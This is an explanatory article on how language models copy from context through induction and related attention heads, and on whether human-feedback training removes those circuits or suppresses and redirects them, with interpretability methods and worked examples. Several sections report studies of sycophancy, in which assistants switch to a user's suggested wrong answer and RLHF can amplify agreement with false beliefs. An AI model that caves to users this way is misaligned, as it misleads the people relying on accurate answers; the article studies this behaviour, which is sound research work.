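# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback remove copying circuits from a language model or only change their effect?

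## How language models copy from context, and how human feedback training changes them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. During pretraining, the model learns to copy from the text so far, called the context. Once a name, a phrase or a line of code has appeared there, the model tends to give it a higher probability of appearing again. Researchers have traced much of this behaviour to components of the network called attention heads.

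Developers then train the base model further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. In one part of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they preferred. Further training changes when a model copies. For example, an assistant that gets a quiz question right may switch to a wrong option because the user has added "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that two assistants built from the same base model can differ in how much such a remark affects their answers. It is harder to establish what changes inside the network, since a model could copy more or less even if its copying heads stayed the same.

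### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

The network processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word is split into several. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". For each token the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a code for the token itself, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

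Since layers only add to the residual stream, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Researchers have since described copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of a token that the model was about to repeat from the context.

A layer contains several attention heads and a block of neurons that works on each position by itself. Only the heads move information from one position to another, so all copying has to pass through them. What a head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ is

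$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. For each $i$, the shares add up to one. The query and key weights determine these shares. The value weights $W_V$ and the output weights $W_O$ determine what the head adds to the residual stream from the positions it attends to.

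Where an attention head attends can be cleanly separated from what it writes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed, so that only the value and output weights in each head affect what it writes. Training can therefore change which tokens a head attends to without changing what it writes, or the reverse. A head's attention also depends on $x$, which earlier layers produce, so it can move to a different token even though none of the head's own weights has changed.

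### The two-head induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues analyzed very small models with attention heads but no neurons. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, judging by a summary measure of their value and output weights. This copying is crude because a head can use only which tokens tend to follow which. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

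A model with two layers can use a much better method, and the small models learned it. For example, after the four tokens "blue chair lamp blue", the next token should be "chair" if the text is repeating itself. The general pattern is A B … A, followed by B.

Copying starts with a previous-token head in an early layer. At every position, this head attends to the previous token and copies information about it to the current position. The residual stream at "chair" then encodes that the current token is "chair" and the previous token was "blue".

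The induction head, in a later layer, does the matching. At the final position, it forms a query from the current token, "blue", and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote about the token before each position. The earlier "blue" therefore matches poorly, and the head attends to "chair", which matches best because "blue" comes before it.

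The head's value and output weights then do the copying. The head reads "chair" at the position it attends to and, at the final position, writes a vector that raises the logit of "chair". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

None of this depends on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a repeating sequence of random tokens, a kind of text absent from its training data, and the heads still attended to the right position.

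Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for the same circuit in larger models. They followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, switching off a head and measuring what the model lost. Induction heads appeared early in pretraining, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, just as the models abruptly became better at using a long context, measured by how much better they predict the 500th token than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads account for most of this ability in models of any size, but they rate their evidence as causal in small models and only correlational in large ones. The question about post-training requires only a weaker claim, that large models contain induction heads and partly depend on them for copying.

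There is now causal evidence for that smaller claim in models of a more realistic size. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it the first time. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, that probability was about 0.004 with one induction head switched off and about 0.0002 with a hundred switched off. Switching off random heads caused no similar drop and often raised the probability. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly favoured the following word to begin with, so there was little for the ablation to remove.

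The location of these heads is less clear. In the 24- and 40-layer models of Olsson and colleagues, most were in the first half of the layers. Bajaj and colleagues found them throughout the layers, and Feucht and colleagues, who used a different test, found them more often in late layers. The location matters because it limits how many later layers could act on the heads' output.

### Scoring a head

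Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Copying means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The test uses random tokens because in ordinary text a head could attend to the right token as a plausible continuation, without any matching.

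For prefix matching, Bajaj and colleagues give an explicit formula. Write down $N$ tokens and then the same $N$ tokens again. The score of a head is

$$S = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention that the head gives to position $j$ from position $i$. With $N = 5$ the sequence is A B C D E A B C D E. The sum starts at position 6, the second A, and takes the attention from there to position 2, the first B. It goes on with the attention from the second B to the first C, from the second C to the first D, and from the second D to the first E. It stops there, since nothing follows E in the first copy. If the four values were 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the score would be 0.75. A perfect induction head would score 1. Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 tokens and call the result the induction score. Other papers say prefix-matching score or next-token matching score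 for much the same quantity.

The copying score measures the head's other function, raising the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues run the head on 25 random tokens, calculate how much its output alone raises each token's logit, and find the share of the total increase that goes to the attended token. They rescale this share to run from −1, where the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, where it raises only the attended token's logit.

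Many studies report only the prefix-matching score, which is risky because a head can attend to the right token but output something else. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that give rise to induction heads. Its probe was worse at finding them when it tested only the attention pattern than when it tested the whole head.

A good score does not guarantee copying in the model's output. Bajaj and colleagues measured a higher average score in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (0.34) than in that of Qwen2.5-7B (0.26), yet Qwen clearly favoured the word that should come next and Llama barely did. This is only a hint, because an average over all heads can hide large differences between them. Both scores also come from random tokens with no question or instruction around them, so they show what a head can do on input that is rather different from a conversation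 with a user.

### Three kinds of copying

The induction circuit explains the simplest kind of copying, which is repeating a string token by token. Models also have a parallel route that copies whole words. Feucht and colleagues found this route with activation patching, which inserts a component's output from one run of the model into another. They took each head's output from a prompt in which a word such as "waxwing" was about to recur, inserted it into a prompt without that word, and measured whether the word's second token became more probable. A head that raises the second token's probability before the model has produced the first is presumably carrying the word as a unit. These heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, attend to the end of the word, where models tend to store its meaning. They overlap little with the heads that copy single tokens.

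Ablation separates the two routes. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text literally. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense strings. It could copy English words in both conditions, since either route is enough for that. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. With its 32 strongest token heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama-3-8B, asked for a loop in Python, wrote a one-line list expression meant to do the same thing. So a model that stops quoting its context word for word may have lost the token route and kept the concept route.

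Retrieval heads are attention heads that find relevant information in a long context and bring it into the answer. For example, the model may have to find a sentence in a hundred pages that answers the user's question. The A B … A pattern that induction heads match may not help, because the last token of the question need not have occurred just before that sentence. A head could be both a retrieval head and an induction head, but researchers would have to test for each.

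The third kind is following a cue, as when "I think the answer is B" makes a model more likely to answer B. Gupta and colleagues studied this by adding one of four cues to multiple-choice questions: a wrong answer suggested by the user, a wrong earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, or an earlier copy of the same question with a wrong label. They say a model caves when it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued wrong option with it. The assistants they tested caved on between 4% and 98% of such questions, depending on the model and the cue.

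To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues reset each head's output at the last token of the prompt to its output on the same question without the cue. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting the top eight heads together undid 69% to 92% of the switches to the cued option, pooled over the four cues. Resetting random sets of eight heads undid at most 8%. They call a head a reader if its strongest attention usually falls on the letter of the cued option, and a writer if resetting it undoes many of the switches but its attention mostly goes elsewhere.

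Cue-following copies a letter from the prompt into the answer, which is copying in a looser sense than "blue chair lamp blue". The test for cue-following heads uses cued questions and the test for induction heads uses random repeats, so a head can pass one and fail the other. Results can also differ between tasks within cue-following. In Gemma-2-2B, resetting seven heads undid 80% of the model's shift toward a suggested answer in multiple choice. When the model wrote its answers freely, resetting the circuit undid only about 16%, and resetting random heads undid up to 7%. Evidence about one kind of copying does not automatically hold for another, so induction scores that survive RLHF are, on their own, weak evidence about whether a model's cue-following heads have changed.

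### What happens after pretraining

Post-training is all training after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three stages, which usually come in this order.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict good answers to prompts, token by token. At this stage, a base model learns to respond to a question instead of continuing the text.

The next stage is preference training, which includes RLHF. In classic RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of pairs but trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers,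 without a reward model. Both methods use judgments of whole answers, and both train the model to avoid some answers as well as to produce others. Developers also use other language models, instead of people, to make these judgments.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, rather than from human preferences.

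Strictly speaking, only preference training uses human feedback. People began calling all of post-training "RLHF" in the months after ChatGPT's release, and this loose usage confuses the question of how human feedback affects copying. Many studies compare a base model with the finished assistant, so they measure the combined effect of every stage and cannot isolate any one of them. Researchers can follow a model stage by stage only if its developer has published the intermediate versions, or checkpoints. These are available for two open model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. In both, the preference stage is DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage is RLVR, so a finding about "the RL stage" of Tulu-3 is not a finding about human feedback.

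Gupta and colleagues summarize a familiar account of how human feedback could make a model follow cues. Raters can prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model can learn that preference, and optimization can then strengthen it. But the method does not require this outcome. Raters who marked down answers that echo a user's mistake would push the model the other way.

### Plain text and chat format

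Post-training also changes the form of the input. A base model receives plain text and continues it. An assistant receives the same words inside a chat format, or chat template, whose special markers separate the user's words from the model's. Lambert uses the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and in the two formats it looks like this:

| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
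| Before the words | nothing | a marker that opens the user's turn |
| The words | The president of the united states in 2006 was | The president of the united states in 2006 was |
| After the words | nothing | a marker that closes the user's turn, then one that opens the assistant's turn |
| Last thing before the model's first token | the word "was" | the assistant marker |

The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with "the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", followed by a jumble of dates and web text. The post-trained Tulu-3 405B replies in two tidy sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and served two terms. Both models reuse the prompt. The base model repeats the prompt's sentence pattern with new names. Olsson and colleagues attribute this sort of loose pattern completion to induction heads, though nobody has traced the heads in this example. The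 post-trained model puts the prompt's words into a full sentence.

A comparison like this one probably changes both the weights and the format. The format could matter by itself because an induction head at the end of the prompt forms its query from the residual stream at the last token. In plain text that token is "was", which the head can match if "was" occurred earlier in the context, but in chat format it is a role marker. The head may therefore attend to a different place even if its weights are identical in both cases. Pretraining also gave a base model little reason to treat these markers as the start of an answer. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested got hardly any questions right in chat format, which leaves few correct answers for a cue to overturn.

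## Three possible changes, and the tests that tell them apart

When an assistant copies less than its base model, the cause could lie in the copying heads, in the layers after them or in the layers before them. Changes in the same three places, with opposite effects, could explain why an assistant copies more, but the case of less copying is easier to follow.

### Removal, downstream suppression and upstream change

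Removal means the copying heads' own weights have changed so that the heads no longer copy on any input. They would fail to copy even when given the base model's residual stream, on which the original heads copied well.

In downstream suppression, the heads still copy, but later heads or blocks of neurons cancel the copy by lowering the copied token's logit or outweigh it by raising the logit of a rival token.

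In an upstream change, the heads' weights still support copying, but earlier layers change the heads' inputs and so what they attend to. These heads would copy as before if they were given the base model's residual stream.

People sometimes say that training "routes around" a circuit. The phrase covers both downstream suppression and upstream change, since the heads keep the ability to copy in both cases.

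Training could make all three changes at once, for example by halving a head's output, shifting some of its attention elsewhere and strengthening a later component that opposes it. Other cases fall between the three. For example, a head's own query weights might change so that it stops copying after an assistant marker but still copies in plain text. This is probably best called a partial change to the head, because removal would stop the copying on all inputs and an upstream change would alter the earlier layers.

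To attribute downstream suppression to RLHF, researchers also need to show that it increased from the base model, because later layers often oppose earlier ones even without RLHF. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%. So if a layer in a finished assistant cancels the one before it, it may have already done so in the base model.

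### A worked example

Take one copying head and two candidates for the next token, B and C. The head attends to an earlier B with attention $a$. If all its attention went there, it would add $s$ to B's logit, so $s$ is the strength of its output. Later components add $d$. B's logit is then

$$\ell_B = a\,s + d$$

and the probability of B against C is

$$p_B = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_B - \ell_C)}}$$

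Let C have a logit of 5. In the base model, the attention is 0.8, the strength is 10 and later components add nothing, so B's logit is 8. This is 3 above C's, giving B a probability of about 0.95.

After post-training, B's logit is 0.8 and its probability is about 0.015. Any of the three changes could have done this:

- Removal: the head's output strength falls from 10 to 1, so B gets 0.8 × 1.
- Downstream suppression: a later component subtracts 7.2, so B gets 8 − 7.2.
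- Upstream change: earlier layers alter the head's inputs, its attention to B falls to 0.08, and B gets 0.08 × 10.

Nobody could tell these three models apart from their answers. (A later component could also leave B at 8 and add 7.2 to C, which gives the same probability. In that case nothing opposes copying in particular, and the model may simply have become surer of C.)

Researchers can tell these changes apart by intervening on the trained model. They can ablate the later component, force the head to use the base model's attention pattern, or give the head the base model's weights. The table shows B's logit after each intervention. Its last row covers a second form of removal, in which changes to the head's own query and key weights lower its attention on every input.

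| What post-training changed | No intervention | Ablate the later component | Import the base model's attention pattern | Import the base model's head weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output strength falls to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Later component subtracts 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earlier layers lower the attention to 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| The head's own query and key weights lower the attention to 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |

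Importing the attention pattern restores copying in both of the last two rows, and only the head weights distinguish the upstream change from the removal.

Real changes are likely to be mixed, in which case no single test restores copying. Suppose the strength falls to 5, the attention falls to 0.4 and a later component subtracts 1.2. B's logit is again 0.8 (0.4 × 5 − 1.2). Ablating the later component raises it to 2. Importing either the attention pattern or the head's output strength alone raises it to 2.8.

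Gupta and colleagues summarize such partial results as the fraction of the difference between two checkpoints that an intervention moves:

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $S$ is the quantity under study, the "own" checkpoint receives the intervention, and the "donor" checkpoint supplies the imported part. In the mixed case, measured in logits, the ablation moves 17% of the difference and each import moves 28%. These shares add up to 72% rather than 100% because attention and strength multiply. Measured in probabilities, the same import of attention moves only 9%, so a small fraction can reflect the choice of measure as much as the size of the cause. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the choice of metric and method can change what a patching experiment seems to show.

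### Ablation, and heads that compensate

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several possible replacements, including zeros, an average, and the component's output on a different prompt (resample ablation). The choice can determine the result. If a suppressing component subtracts about 7.2 from B's logit on every prompt, its average output does too, so replacing its output with that average barely changes that logit. Replacing it with zeros would reveal the suppression, but may also leave the residual stream in a state that later layers never received during training.

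Ablating the copying head itself, without searching for a suppressor, gives only limited evidence of whether the model still depends on that head. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to a token's logit, from its total effect, which is how far the logit moves when researchers ablate the component and let all later layers react.

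In the worked example, the copying head's direct effect on B's logit is 8 under downstream suppression and 0.8 under removal or upstream change. Its total effect could be 0.8 in all three cases. Under downstream suppression, this happens if the suppressor acts only in response to the copying, as a copy-suppression head does. Ablating the copying head then also stops the suppression, and B's logit falls from 0.8 to 0. So a small total effect does not show that a head has stopped copying. The direct effect is the better measure here, though it misses any effect a head has through later heads.

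McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's direct effect often differs from the effect of ablating it. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated its layers one at a time. They expected each ablation to lower the most likely token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute more to that token's logit, and later blocks of neurons, which had been lowering the logit, lowered it less. The compensation was only partial, and the task was recalling facts rather than copying, but nothing in the result suggests that later layers wouldn't also compensate for ablated copying heads.

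Compensation could make a copying head look less important than it was. For example, the head might contribute 8 to B's logit, with a backup head that contributes nothing while the first one works. When researchers ablate the first head, the backup adds 5, so B ties with C instead of losing clearly. Suppressors could have backups too. If a second suppressor takes over when researchers ablate the first, copying does not return, and they may wrongly rule out downstream suppression.

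Compensation may have occurred in the cue-following experiments. In four of five models, Gupta and colleagues searched 40 to 50 heads and found that ablating the best one lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. Yet resetting eight heads together undid most of the switches in three models. Compensation would explain the contrast, but so would eight heads that each contributed part of the effect from the start. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to measure the other heads' direct effects before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did for layers.

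A role can also shift from one head to another during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained small Pythia models after adding or withholding the pretraining examples that most affected one induction head. In the model with 14 million parameters, induction scores changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the model with 160 million, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. This observation is preliminary and concerns pretraining data, not human feedback. It is still a reason to score every head in the trained model again, because researchers who track only the heads they found in the base model could mistake such a shift for the loss of the whole circuit.

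### Exchanging outputs, attention patterns and weights

Unlike ablation, which removes an activation, activation patching inserts one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of patching an activation from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the activation was enough to cause the shift in that context. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as names for this family of methods.

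If the answer stays the same, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. That is a little too strong, because the information may be in several places at once, making one patch too weak to change the answer, or later layers may compensate for the patch.

To study the effect of training, researchers can keep the prompt the same and exchange parts between two checkpoints. For an attention-pattern swap, they run both checkpoints on the prompt and record where every head attends. They then rerun one checkpoint with the other's patterns in chosen layers, leaving its weights unchanged. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that a checkpoint gives its usual logits when its own recorded patterns are put back in. They also swapped patterns in randomly chosen layers, since any foreign pattern might disturb the model. In two pairs of checkpoints, swapping the patterns in six middle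 layers transferred most of the difference in how strongly a suggested answer swayed the model.

A successful swap shows that the difference lies in where the heads attend. It does not show whether that difference comes from the heads' own query and key weights, which would mean removal, or from the inputs from earlier layers, which would mean upstream change. Swapping only the query vectors or only the key vectors narrows the possibilities but still does not distinguish the two, because each vector depends on both the head's weights and its input.

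Copying weights addresses that problem directly, but the transplanted base-model head then receives inputs from the post-trained model. Suppose post-training cut the head's output strength to 1 and also changed how earlier layers encode the previous token. The transplant restores the strength to 10, but the base model's head matches the new encoding only weakly and gives B an attention of 0.08. B's logit stays at 0.8, so the test doesn't detect the change in the head's weights.

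A null result from weight copying therefore needs a positive control, which is a transplant that does change behaviour. Gupta and colleagues gave an assistant the base model's query and output weights for six cue-following heads, and caving barely changed. In the positive control, copying early layers from a fine-tuned model into the base model raised caving a lot. This shows that transplanted weights can change behaviour in another model, but not that these six heads could process their new inputs properly.

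Researchers can also do the reverse transplant, putting the trained head into the base model. Removal predicts that B's logit there falls from 8 to 0.8, while downstream suppression and upstream change both predict that it stays at 8. This test is close to the definition of removal because it runs the trained head on the base model's own inputs. But the base model has to be able to do the task. Gupta and colleagues used two base models that answered 3% and 17% of the uncued questions correctly in chat format, and they treat the result as weak evidence.

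### What a plain-text prompt can reveal

Changing the prompt takes much less work than any of these interventions. Post-training might lower B's logit only when the prompt contains role markers, either because a later component subtracts 7.2 after an assistant marker or because earlier layers turn the head's attention away from B in a conversation. In both cases, B's logit would return to 8 in plain text. If the head's output strength has fallen to 1 instead, B's logit would stay at 0.8 with or without role markers.

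If copying returns in plain text, removal cannot fully explain the loss unless other heads do the copying there. Downstream suppression and upstream change both remain possible, because the chat format could trigger either. If copying does not return, all three explanations remain possible, since a suppressor or a change in earlier layers may act in every format.

The base model also needs testing in both formats, since the format alone can affect the results. It even reversed a comparison for some of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested.

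### What attention scores and probes leave open

An attention score measured inside a model depends on both the head's weights and its inputs, and it doesn't measure what the head writes. Relying on the score alone would give the wrong answer in two cases from the worked example. The head's attention to B falls from 0.8 to 0.08 under upstream change even though its weights are intact, and it stays at 0.8 when the output strength collapses.

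A stronger check is to measure how much the head contributes to copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* does this with a prompt that contains a random pattern A B C once and later ends in A B. The head's contribution is how much C's logit drops when the head's output is set to zero. In the smallest Pythia model, this contribution and the prefix-matching score rose together during training. In a larger model, the two measures could diverge because other parts of the model compensate for the missing head.

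Attention to a letter can also result from the model's choice of answer instead of causing it. Gupta and colleagues checked this on questions with no cue. When the model happened to choose the wrong letter that a cue would have named, the reader heads in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 attended most to that letter on 22% to 47% of questions, compared with 4% when the model answered correctly. These heads can evidently attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it, so the correlation between their attention and caving overstates how much they read the cue.

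Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, raise a similar problem. After any of the three changes, a sensitive probe could probably still find B in the residual stream, because the head writes at least a little of it in each case. This would not show that the later layers use it.

Information that can be read from a model's activations isn't necessarily used by the model, as an experiment by Gupta and colleagues illustrates. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates questions a model is confident about from questions it is not. If low confidence makes models cave, pushing the activations toward the confident side should reduce caving. In one setting, using the assistant version of Gemma-2-9B, the push changed measured confidence by up to 0.41 but caving by at most 0.03. Across 13 settings in four model families, as confidence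 rose, caving fell in seven and increased in six.

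## What the training objective and the size of the weight changes suggest

The training method gives some reason to expect one kind of change over the other, even before anyone intervenes on a particular model. RLHF raises the probability of answers that score well, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

### The objective and its optimum

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for that answer. In the form given by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, the objective for one prompt is to maximize

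$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence counts. Lambert explains that such a limit is needed because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and training can over-optimize it.

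To find the best possible $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. With this in place of $r$, the reference probabilities cancel and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

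Because the first term does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. This optimum is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, a copied answer B and an alternative C. Dividing one optimal probability by the other removes $Z$:

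$$\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(C)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)} + \frac{r(B) - r(C)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model gives B a probability of 0.9, its log-odds are $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. At a probability of 0.1 they are −2.20, so the shift is 4.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, C's reward has to be only 0.44 higher than B's to produce that shift. The larger drop in the earlier example, from 0.95 to 0.015, is a shift of 7.2 and requires a reward gap of 0.72. Fairly modest preferences can therefore reverse what a model does on a prompt if training gets close to the optimum.

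### What the objective leaves open

The objective $J$ depends only on the probabilities of answers, so two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on the training prompts get the same value of $J$, even if their internal computations differ. The three models in the worked example, which reached 0.015 by removal, downstream suppression and upstream change, would score equally well on that prompt. Which of them training produces depends on the starting weights, the optimizer and the other training prompts.

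The main argument against removal is that an assistant has to copy on those other prompts, such as when it quotes a contract, repeats a customer's name, reuses a variable in code or follows an instruction to answer with one of the words supplied. Suppose the copying head from the worked example also supplies the next token of a name, again with a probability of 0.95. If the head's output strength falls from 10 to 1, the probability of the right token drops to 0.015. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for that one token is about 0.29, and the misspelt name probably loses reward as well. The model avoids both losses if a suppressor acts only on a user's wrong answer, or if an earlier layer redirects the head only in that situation.

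This makes removal unlikely, but not impossible, for heads with many uses. The parallel routes for tokens and whole words suggest that other heads could sometimes take over the useful copying. A cue-following head may do little else that the training prompts require. The training set may also contain few prompts that call for quotation, and the objective doesn't constrain the model's behavior on prompts outside that set. The penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned reference, so it doesn't protect a head that supervised fine-tuning has already altered.

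### When human feedback increases agreement

So far the argument has assumed that human feedback discourages copying, and it need not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training towards the optimum makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that

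$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here. The result follows from the formula for $\pi^*$, under which the new rate of agreement equals the reference average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by the reference average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Agreement on a prompt increases exactly when $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher on average among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When optimization is weak (large $\beta$), comparing the average rewards is enough.

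For example, suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer receives a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting one. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises the rate to 76%. If correcting answers receive the higher reward instead, the rate falls to about 5%. Under the first reward, a model that initially agrees only 1% of the time would reach about 7%, so agreement rises by fewer percentage points when the reference model already gives the correct answer with high probability.

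The reward gap can come from the people who compare answers, but a majority for agreement does not guarantee one. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the gap depends on the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair and 1% of the time in a tenth. The nine contribute about +0.41 each and the tenth about −4.6, so the average is negative and the reward favours correction, even though raters leaned towards agreement in nine of the ten kinds.

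Shapira and colleagues measured how common the gap is by taking factual questions with a user's mistake added, generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scoring them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They also had a fine-tuned model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it had the higher average reward and fell on the others. A separate checkpoint trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, also agreed more often than the fine-tuned model.

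The theorem assumes unlimited preference data and an exact optimum, neither of which real training has. The selection experiment is more robust. Picking the best of several answers changes no weights, yet it shifted agreement in both directions. A change in how often answers agree with the user is therefore not evidence by itself that copying heads have changed. If the same reward favours agreement on a third of the prompts and correction on the rest, a uniform change to the copying heads would fit it badly, and a change that depends on the prompt would fit better.

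### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training with each of seven algorithms. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The paper's table gives one or two models for each algorithm.

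| Algorithm | Model | What training favoured | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu-3 8B | preferred answers | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu-3 70B | preferred answers | 95.2% |
| KTO | Llama-3 8B | preferred answers | 81.2% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | preferred answers | 76.9% |
| SimPO | Llama-3 8B Instruct | preferred answers | 86.5% |
| PPO | Mistral 7B | correct mathematics | 80.8% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | correct mathematics | 68.5% |
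| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | correct solutions | 77.0% |

KTO, ORPO and SimPO are related to DPO, while GRPO and PRIME, like PPO, generate new answers during training. The list includes no chat assistant trained with PPO against a reward model of human preferences, which is the case most relevant to this question. The Tulu-3 rows are the most useful because researchers have also tracked cue-following across that family's training stages.

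Preference training can also change most of a model's weights. DPO left only 7.7% of the weights unchanged in Zephyr 7B, which its developers had not first fine-tuned on similar data. Conversely, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers left about 90% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the share of weights that change depends mainly on how close the training answers are to what the model would already produce. Dropping the KL penalty made hardly any difference in their test (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it).

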